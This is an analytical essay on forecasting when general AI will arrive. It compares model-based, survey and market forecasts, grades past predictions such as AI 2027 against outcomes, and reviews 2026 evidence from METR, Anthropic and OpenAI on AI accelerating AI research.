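Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that (uplift − 1) doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Reaching 20 would then take 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. Raising the target from 20 to 32, the figure in the full model, adds less than four months. For time horizons, by contrast, raising the target from a month to a century added almost three and a half years.

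The difficulty now is estimating the present uplift, which nobody has measured well. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought these figures were too low because developers who find AI useful were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated it at 4 in an April survey. If the uplift was 1.2 in August, and Kokotajlo's other numbers are right, the forecast date moves to May 2029.

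The evidence for the growth rate is also weaker than it looks. The uplift reported in surveys at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Staff may exaggerate, but Lifland and colleagues point out that a constant exaggeration wouldn't change the trend much. However, according to a note in the AI Futures Project's update, the first figure was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and the second was a geometric mean from a later survey. Some of the growth may come from comparing different groups and different averages.

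The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's yearly revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecaster extends that relation and guesses how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing the company uses to serve customers, so it can rise without the models improving.

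Kokotajlo was struck that horizons, uplift and revenue gave him nearly the same date, which is some evidence that the forecast doesn't depend on any single measure. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the project concedes that its members may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed what they already believed. Lifland had seen the simple uplift formula's results before he set his own uplift inputs. It would be a stronger check if people who expect general AI much later chose their own values for the same inputs.

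The three forecasters used the same model in August but disagreed. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it. The project published a newer forecast in November.

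Critics often say such models contain too many guesses, and the usual reply is that forecasters without a model are guessing too, but don't show their numbers. Another response is to build a simpler model and see whether the forecast changes. Kwa (2026) did this at METR in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. His date is later than most of those from August, but it is for a more demanding milestone, the automation of 99% of AI research rather than of coding.

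### Asking people

Surveys can cover abilities that no test measures, because the people answering can consider anything they know. They also depend heavily on the question.

The medians of 2047 and 2116 mentioned at the start come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. The first is for when unaided machines will outperform people at every task, and the second is for when all human occupations will become fully automatable. These seem to describe nearly the same thing, since an occupation is made of tasks. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as ability. But the second question asked when occupations would become automatable, not when employers would automate them. Perhaps respondents thought of tests when they read "every task" and of nurses and teachers when they read "all occupations".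 If so, the second median may better reflect how hard researchers think those jobs are for machines.

Small changes in wording also affect the forecasts. AI Impacts asked some researchers for the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, and others for the chance that it would happen within a given number of years. According to Sarma and colleagues, such differences in framing can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Someone with a worked-out view should give consistent answers to both forms. The AI Futures Project concludes that most experts haven't thought much about the question. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median for full automation moved by 48 years.

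The Forecasting Research Institute tries to do better by asking the same panel repeatedly and including superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. In April and May 2026, its median specialist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI existed. Assuming it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for specialists and 2047 for superforecasters. The specialists' forecasts therefore imply a 40% chance of general AI by 2050 (half of 80%), which is too low to support a headline such as "experts expect general AI by 2050". The typical specialist would put the chance at 50% only for a date some years later.

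Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. In late July 2026, its median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Each question lists tests that a single system has to pass. The tests for weakly general AI include holding a typed conversation well enough to seem human, answering questions from a school mathematics exam and learning an old video game. The second question requires the system to assemble a model car and hold a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to identify the machine.

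| Who was asked, and when | What has to exist | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines able to do every occupation | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's specialists, spring 2026 | AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
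| Its superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One system that passes a short list of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One system that passes harder tests, including robotics | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project's three forecasters, August 2026 | An Automated Coder | November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 |

The dates in the table run from 2027 to 2116, and much of that range comes from the different targets in the middle column. But targets alone can't explain the gap between the Metaculus users and the specialists. A system that passed every Metaculus test might still be a poor accountant, but the remaining progress seems unlikely to take 18 years. The two groups must also disagree about how fast AI will progress. Sarma and colleagues add that so few forecasts of this kind have come due that nobody can say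 which group deserves more trust.

### Forecasting social work

Hardly any of these methods measures work with people. A computing anchor based on the brain covers such work in principle, because people use their brains for it too, but this assumes that enough computing brings every ability a brain has. METR says that most jobs, unlike its tasks, require dealing with other people and have results that no program can score. The AI Futures Model doesn't measure such work either.

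AI companies' revenue could reflect AI's work with people, such as teaching, since parents might pay for an AI teacher. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project noted that this revenue, then about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031 if that growth continued. Companies could hardly earn that much by selling code alone. But at present levels, total revenue doesn't show whether any of the money came from work with people.

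The Metaculus questions include conversations that test whether a machine can pass for a person. This is a social test of a sort, but it doesn't measure how well the machine can help someone. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition includes the social side of office jobs. Both forecasts are still people's estimates rather than extrapolations from a measured trend.

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting general AI. It describes attempts to measure the gap, including a real café and a shop where AI managers have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Researchers could get better measurements by recording how long an AI manager runs the business before a person has to step in, and repeating the test with each new model.

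Forecasters could also measure how long an AI system can run a class without help from an adult in the room. A school year of 39 weeks at 25 hours a week is 975 hours of class time. A system that could manage one hour without help would need almost ten doublings to manage the year. That would take a little over three years if each doubling took four months, and almost six years if each took seven. The one-hour starting point and the doubling times are assumptions, because nobody has made these measurements.

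## How the forecasts have fared

Forecasters who have worked out a path to general AI in 2035 usually also have a view about next year, which we can check without waiting until 2035.

### Marking a forecast early

The simplest way to check the forecasts is to look at their dated interim predictions. In August 2021 Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story that described AI's progress year by year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that someone who read the story in 2025 without noticing the date could have mistaken it for a somewhat garbled history of the previous four years. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, helped write AI 2027 and so isn't a neutral judge, but anyone can compare the story with what happened.

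When forecasters give probabilities, we can score them. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$B = (p-o)^2$$

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a certain but wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. In 2022, a group of superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did reach it, so their score is (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95. This one question is weak evidence of their skill, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. Forecasters get their best expected score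 by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so, and 0.25 if she says 10% to sound bolder.

Another check is whether a forecaster's revisions drift in one direction. If she expects to raise her probability next month, she should raise it now. Her median date, however, can drift even if she has made no mistake. Suppose she gives general AI a 10% chance of arriving in each year that begins without it. Her median date is then always about six and a half years away, so it moves a year later with each year that passes without general AI. Her probability that it arrives within a fixed ten-year period starts at 65%. That probability falls to 61% if the first year passes without general AI and jumps to 100% if general AI arrives, and the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 65%. A median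 that keeps moving later is therefore weak evidence of error, while one that keeps moving earlier is stronger evidence.

### Early dates since 1956

John McCarthy and three colleagues expected a selected group to make a significant advance in one summer, according to their proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

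In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Over a third of the dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' dates resembled laypeople's, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates hadn't yet arrived. Expertise in AI apparently didn't help people predict when human-level AI would arrive, although experts who volunteer a date in public may be more enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues.

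Surveys partly avoid that problem because they also reach people who wouldn't have volunteered a date. In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later judged their answers, taken together, "just right". In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. If the Navier–Stokes proof stands, AI solved such a problem less than two years after the survey, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

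### Experts and superforecasters

The most careful comparison comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate and biosecurity. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the results AI went on to achieve, and the average Brier score if we treat each result as a yes-or-no question.

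| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average Brier score | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Superforecasters and experts both did far worse than someone who had said 50% every time. But all four events happened, so judging forecasters on these alone favors optimists. On the same tournament's green technology questions, the more optimistic forecasts were less accurate. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts were also less accurate than superforecasters about how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Experts may have done better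 on AI because they were optimistic about their own field, not because they understood it better.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

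The tournament was also meant to show whose long-range views deserve trust. It couldn't, because people who did well on the short-run questions had no consistent view of the long-run risks. We would have the same problem if we asked a machine when general AI will arrive. AI systems have probably caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test introduced by Karger, Bastani and colleagues, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the questions run from a week to ten years, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, and the test is too new for any ten-year question to have come due. That limitation holds even though Good Judgment has an interest in the dispute, since it sells superforecasters' predictions.

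In a newer survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

Some forecasts have been fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the corrected outcome was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 points too low. These forecasts covered only one year, and OpenAI's o3 had already raised the FrontierMath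 score from 2% to 24%, so the respondents had a steep trend to extrapolate.

### Todd's scorecard

Todd joined the Institute's panel in August 2025, and in October 2026 he compared his own answers and other people's with events.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome by Todd's account |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
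| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated progress, superforecasters and the public most of all. "Almost everyone" is too strong, since the people in Epoch AI's comparison predicted the FrontierMath result almost exactly. Todd also marked his own forecasts and chose which questions to discuss. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within the ranges he had given. The other two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were too low, and both concern tasks whose results can be checked. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the companies by the end of 2026 may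 turn out too high.

One of Todd's explanations is useful for reading any benchmark. He had treated a rise from 10% to 12% as the same size as a rise from 2% to 4%, but on a steady trend the rise from 2% to 4% is much larger. A model that scores 2% solves one problem for every 49 it fails. If the ratio of solved to failed problems doubles at regular intervals, the score goes 2%, 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%. Someone who had seen the first two scores and expected two more points each time would have predicted 14% instead of 57%. In early 2025, Todd was also unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the fast and slow trends.

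He found company leaders somewhat too optimistic. By his rule of thumb, what they promised within six months arrived in six to 18 months. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, looks much harsher. As of August, it had settled five well-known forecasts and counted only the Olympiad gold medal as a success. The forecasts it counted as failures included Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year.

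The two verdicts are compatible, because the website counts a forecast that comes true a month late as a failure, just like one that never comes true. A leader whose forecasts always took three times as long as he said would score zero there, but his forecasts would still be useful. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research is sceptical of this forecast in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Late 2026 was then about 21 months away. Tripling that gives mid-2030, if Todd's factor holds over periods that long, which nobody has been able to test.

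### Grading AI 2027

Few forecasts make as many dated claims as AI 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that progress in 2025 ran at 65% of the scenario's pace overall, meaning that twelve months of real time brought about eight months of the scenario's progress. The figure depends on the method of averaging. Across 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo sensibly averaged by category instead, which made their own scenario look less accurate.

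They judged most of their descriptions on pace, including one of AI agents that impress in demonstrations but bungle tasks in practice. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but its lead was closer to zero to two months. They admit that some passages were easy to get right because they were already true at publication.

By August 2026 the project put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. Some of that rise may come from a change in the questions, since the graders had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. They also recorded clear misses. The scenario had the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but AI Futures Project had seen no sign of that. The largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. The scenario's revenue forecast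 was too low, since its leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's real figure was around $65 billion, according to Todd.

Kokotajlo makes a forecast by assuming that progress will continue at the same fraction of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. This method is weak because the scenario's first two years mostly extend trends, while its dramatic events in 2027 depend on AI speeding up its own development. Accurate predictions for 2025 and early 2026 are therefore little evidence about whether AI will do that.

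### How the medians moved

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists its members' earlier forecasts, which can be checked for drift. Kokotajlo's median for general AI was about 2070 in 2018, then moved to 2050, 2030, 2029 and, in December 2022, 2027. The first two medians are reconstructed from probabilities he had given. Lifland's median moved earlier five times, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. By the test above, both men were slow to believe the evidence in those years. Since then their medians have moved in both directions.

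| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for general AI | Lifland's median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, with AI 2027 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

General AI here means Top-Expert-Dominating AI. In 2025 Lifland switched to later dates after corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. In April 2026 both men switched to earlier dates because AI had improved at coding faster than they expected. AI Futures Project also cites the success of Claude Code, which was earning at a rate of $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder also moved earlier, from late 2029 in January 2026 to mid-2028 in April and November 2027 in August. Lifland's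 moved from 2032 to mid-2030 and then January 2030.

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035. The common retelling that AI 2027 "moved AGI from 2027 to 2034" is wrong. In April 2025, AI 2027 gave 2027 as the most likely single year, which is different from the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 12% to 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median falls in 2029. In January 2026, several newspapers compared the old most likely year with the output of the project's new model. They also took that output for Kokotajlo's view, when the website was showing results from Lifland's inputs. Some later accounts still treat 2027 as a promise. Observer, for example, refers to "that prophesied AGI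 moment".

These forecasts will be harder to judge in future. Before August 2026, the project was unclear about whether they allowed for a government slowing AI down. They now assume that no government will, so if one does and the predicted date passes, the forecast won't have failed.

### Sceptics by the same standard

Sceptics tend to say what AI will never do, without a date or a probability, so their forecasts are hard to score. When they do give a date, a near one carries little risk. Someone who had predicted every January since 1956 that general AI wouldn't arrive that year would have been right 70 times by the end of 2025. Marcus therefore deserves only a little credit for making that prediction in January 2025, though more than Musk, who had predicted the opposite. Marcus also predicted that agents would be much hyped in 2025 but unreliable outside narrow uses, and that AI would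 replace less than a tenth of the workforce. Those claims were riskier, and both held up. In March 2026 Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, called forecasts of imminent general AI "widely off the mark". That is fair to the forecasts whose dates had passed, but the median dates in the table above were still in the future.

Marcus has done worse at predicting what models can do. Todd recalls that Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, was among the few who predicted AI's rise in mathematics in July 2025, and that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". In 2022 Marcus offered Musk a bet on five things AI would not manage by 2029. One was turning any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a program can check. The bet has three years to run and "any proof" is a strict condition, but a model has already translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean,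 a language for writing such checkable proofs. Another was working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and Marcus may still be right about that.

LeCun made a bolder claim in January 2022, that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn from text that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Within about a year, models were correctly answering what happens to the object. Bouchard's doubt that language models could have a correct new idea was proved wrong at least as quickly.

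Sceptics have been wrong most often when they said AI could not do a particular task with a clear answer. Their best forecasts were that ordinary work would change slowly. The commentator Hanania likewise argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that the sceptics' opponents were right that AI would improve fast, but that it has yet to transform the world.

### From test scores to classrooms

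Forecasters mostly expected slower progress on checkable tasks than occurred, but most correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now, as Todd agrees. An older analysis of Metaculus forecasts, which Open Philanthropy published, similarly found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing, AI publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

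Forecasters have been too slow about AI, but their record is a reason to move dates earlier only for questions like the ones it covers. The 38 settled questions from the 2022 tournament were about AI benchmarks and other signs of AI progress, energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons. Todd's questions were about test scores, time horizons, revenue and use at work. None of these questions was about whether AI could teach a class, look after a patient or manage a team.

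The nearest case is a 2016 forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, that radiologists would no longer be reading scans within five years. In a June 2026 interview, quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he gives two reasons why he was wrong. Hospitals did more scans when AI made reading them cheaper, and he had based his picture of the profession on one former student, who didn't much like people and had found a post where he only interpreted scans. Townhall, a conservative American site, uses the story to argue against regulating AI, which doesn't follow from it, but Hinton's own account is informative. His forecast about the job failed because he left out radiologists' other work, but he was broadly right about reading scans, the checkable part, since by his estimate about a hundred AI systems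 for it now have US federal approval.

A forecaster who knew teaching only from marking fractions could make the same mistake. Models already know enough mathematics to teach it, and the benchmark errors are a reason to have forecast that earlier, but they are no reason to expect a model that could settle a quarrel any sooner. The accurate forecasts about employment also don't show that forecasts of slow change in the 2030s will prove right. Predicting "no large effect yet" is similar to Marcus's "not this year", and the rule that assumed no change also did well in the tournament.

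To build a track record on such work, forecasters would need questions about it that can be settled within a year or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel runs for three years, according to *Introducing LEAP*, so it could ask for dated forecasts of how many hours an AI system can run a class alone. Counting hours would be safer than asking the panel later whether AI "can teach". The Institute had to revise its first report after titotal and other critics showed that it had misdescribed the answers to a question that depended on what the experts would later say.

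## Whether AI that does AI research would close the remaining gaps

The shortest forecasts of general AI no longer assume that language models will pick up social work through scaling alone. They assume that models will become good enough at AI research to find whatever is missing, as Patel came to believe in November 2026. In outline:

1. AI research suits language models, because a program can check most of its results quickly.
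2. Models already speed up this research, and better models will speed it up more.
3. Before long, AI will therefore become a Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human AI researchers.
4. **The Superhuman AI Researcher will find what models lack, such as continual learning, and build Top-Expert-Dominating AI.**
5. Top-Expert-Dominating AI can do virtually all mental work, including work with people.

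Only the step in bold takes AI from research to the full range of work, and nobody can test it directly yet. The new evidence published in November concerns the steps before it, and little evidence of that kind existed a year earlier. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) noted that some economic models predicted many years of progress within months once AI automated the research, but that researchers still disagreed significantly.

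### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and saw data on computing, headcount and AI use, as well as test scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is less certain of its overall estimate than that interval implies, and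 would not be surprised if the true speed-up were near 1.3 or 3 times.

The ratio depends on the earlier rate as much as on the recent one. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the ratio is 1.9, but it would be 1.4 if the earlier rate were 13.5 points. METR also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This may differ from the Anthropic-only result because Anthropic's earlier figures understated its progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. In the second case, Anthropic's own models may be the better guide. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

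Much of the acceleration also comes from models that nobody outside the company can try. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based only on the released models, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next.) An earlier Anthropic estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7.

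METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Readers can't check that guess, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He also said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it was hard to say by how much.

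In August Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR's access revealed that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and stated that a higher figure was plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the danger from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

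The index mostly measures tasks with checkable results, which METR lists among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. METR also questions how far the speed-up extends to broader, less clearly specified tasks. So even if Anthropic made two years' progress in one year, its models may not have improved as much at tasks like helping an upset child.

### How much faster the researchers work

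Doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than making researchers twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, although she didn't work on her colleagues' study or see the unredacted version. Models improve through better methods and more computing. If computing grows no faster than before, all the extra speed has to come from better methods. Finding those methods takes experiments as well as people, and experiments need computing too.

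Her reasoning fits in one formula. If progress is $a$ times as fast as before, and better methods used to supply a share $s$ of it, researchers' labour must have become more productive by a factor of

$$U = \left(1+\frac{a-1}{s}\right)^2$$

The square comes from assuming that labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so quadrupling labour alone only doubles discoveries. If methods supplied half of past progress, doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve three times as fast, which requires labour to be nine times as productive. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and estimates that labour must be four to nine times as productive. She then raises her estimate to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

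The result is very sensitive to METR's estimate. If methods supply half of progress, an acceleration of 1.3 requires 2.6 times the labour, and an acceleration of 3 requires 25 times.

Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model, which seems to support Cotra's figure. But the reports came from informal polls on the company's chat system, and METR considered them very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People may also finish many more tasks without producing much more of value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants typically said that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

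### What OpenAI's agents can and can't do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November, estimates the share of individual research tasks that the company's coding agents completed on their own. Between March and October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. The estimates come from real use inside the company, and staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved, so the figures don't measure progress on a fixed set of tasks.

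The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that they succeeded at 29% of tasks that involved building environments in which to train and test models. This last skill matters for teaching, because AI could practise on simulated pupils only once a convincing simulated classroom had been built.

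People also still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI researchers working on safety and later-stage training credited humans with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pretraining researchers had worked out ideas jointly with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the agents' remaining weaknesses include research judgement and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished may still need substantial correction.

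The work that agents can't do may come to limit how fast AI research moves. If a project takes 100 hours and AI reduces 80 of them to almost nothing, the other 20 remain, so the project is at most five times as fast. OpenAI made a similar point in September, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), and named computing power as another possible limit. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

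OpenAI's data show a much smaller overall acceleration than Anthropic's. According to the same Russian report, progress on OpenAI's version of the Epoch index has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 1.2 times Epoch's own figure of 14 points a year since late 2024. The comparison is rough because the two rates come from different versions of the index and overlapping periods, but it gives some reason not to assume that every leading company is moving twice as fast.

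Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects a larger effect soon. He thinks AI could produce many basic advances in pretraining in quick succession "as soon as 2027", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He argues that researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years, and that OpenAI's models began answering old mathematical questions one after another once they were good enough. But he says automation explains only part of OpenAI's faster pretraining progress in 2026, whereas METR thinks it explains most of the current acceleration at Anthropic.

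### The forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. In August, Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now say it will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much, although the group urges the companies to slow it substantially.

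They estimate that AI alone is now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling and the effects of the causes multiply together, the factor is $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.74. They then use several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive.

| Method | Date | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 | Further automation adds no more speed |
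| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 | The same |
| Extend the rise in AI's help with software research per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 | July if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, December if staff reports are accurate |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 | Staff don't exaggerate a growing amount |
| Run the full AI Futures Model and keep the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | The model is otherwise sound |

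The similarity of these dates is only limited evidence that they are right, because most of the methods rely on figures from Anthropic, and an error in those figures would affect several of them at once. The last method also relies on runs that were very unlikely under its own model. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model put the chance of an acceleration of 1.7 by November below 4%. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues assume the error was mostly in the model and looked for it, but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to show an acceleration of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

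Cotra calculates that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond the best people) within a year. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data on automation and found that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz changed his forecast only slightly because he had already expected something like METR's result. He lists undiscovered bottlenecks and faulty estimates among the reasons it could take longer.

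A sceptic can accept that AI is speeding up AI research and still doubt these dates. Suppose that a year's worth of progress at the old pace now takes six months. If each further year's worth takes 30% less time than the one before, ten years' worth will take 19 months. If the pace merely stays doubled, it will take five years. If ideas get harder to find slightly faster than AI improves, so that each year's worth takes 10% longer than the last, it will take eight years. We can't tell which of these will happen from Anthropic's data for the last year, which shows that the pace has increased but not how long it will keep increasing.

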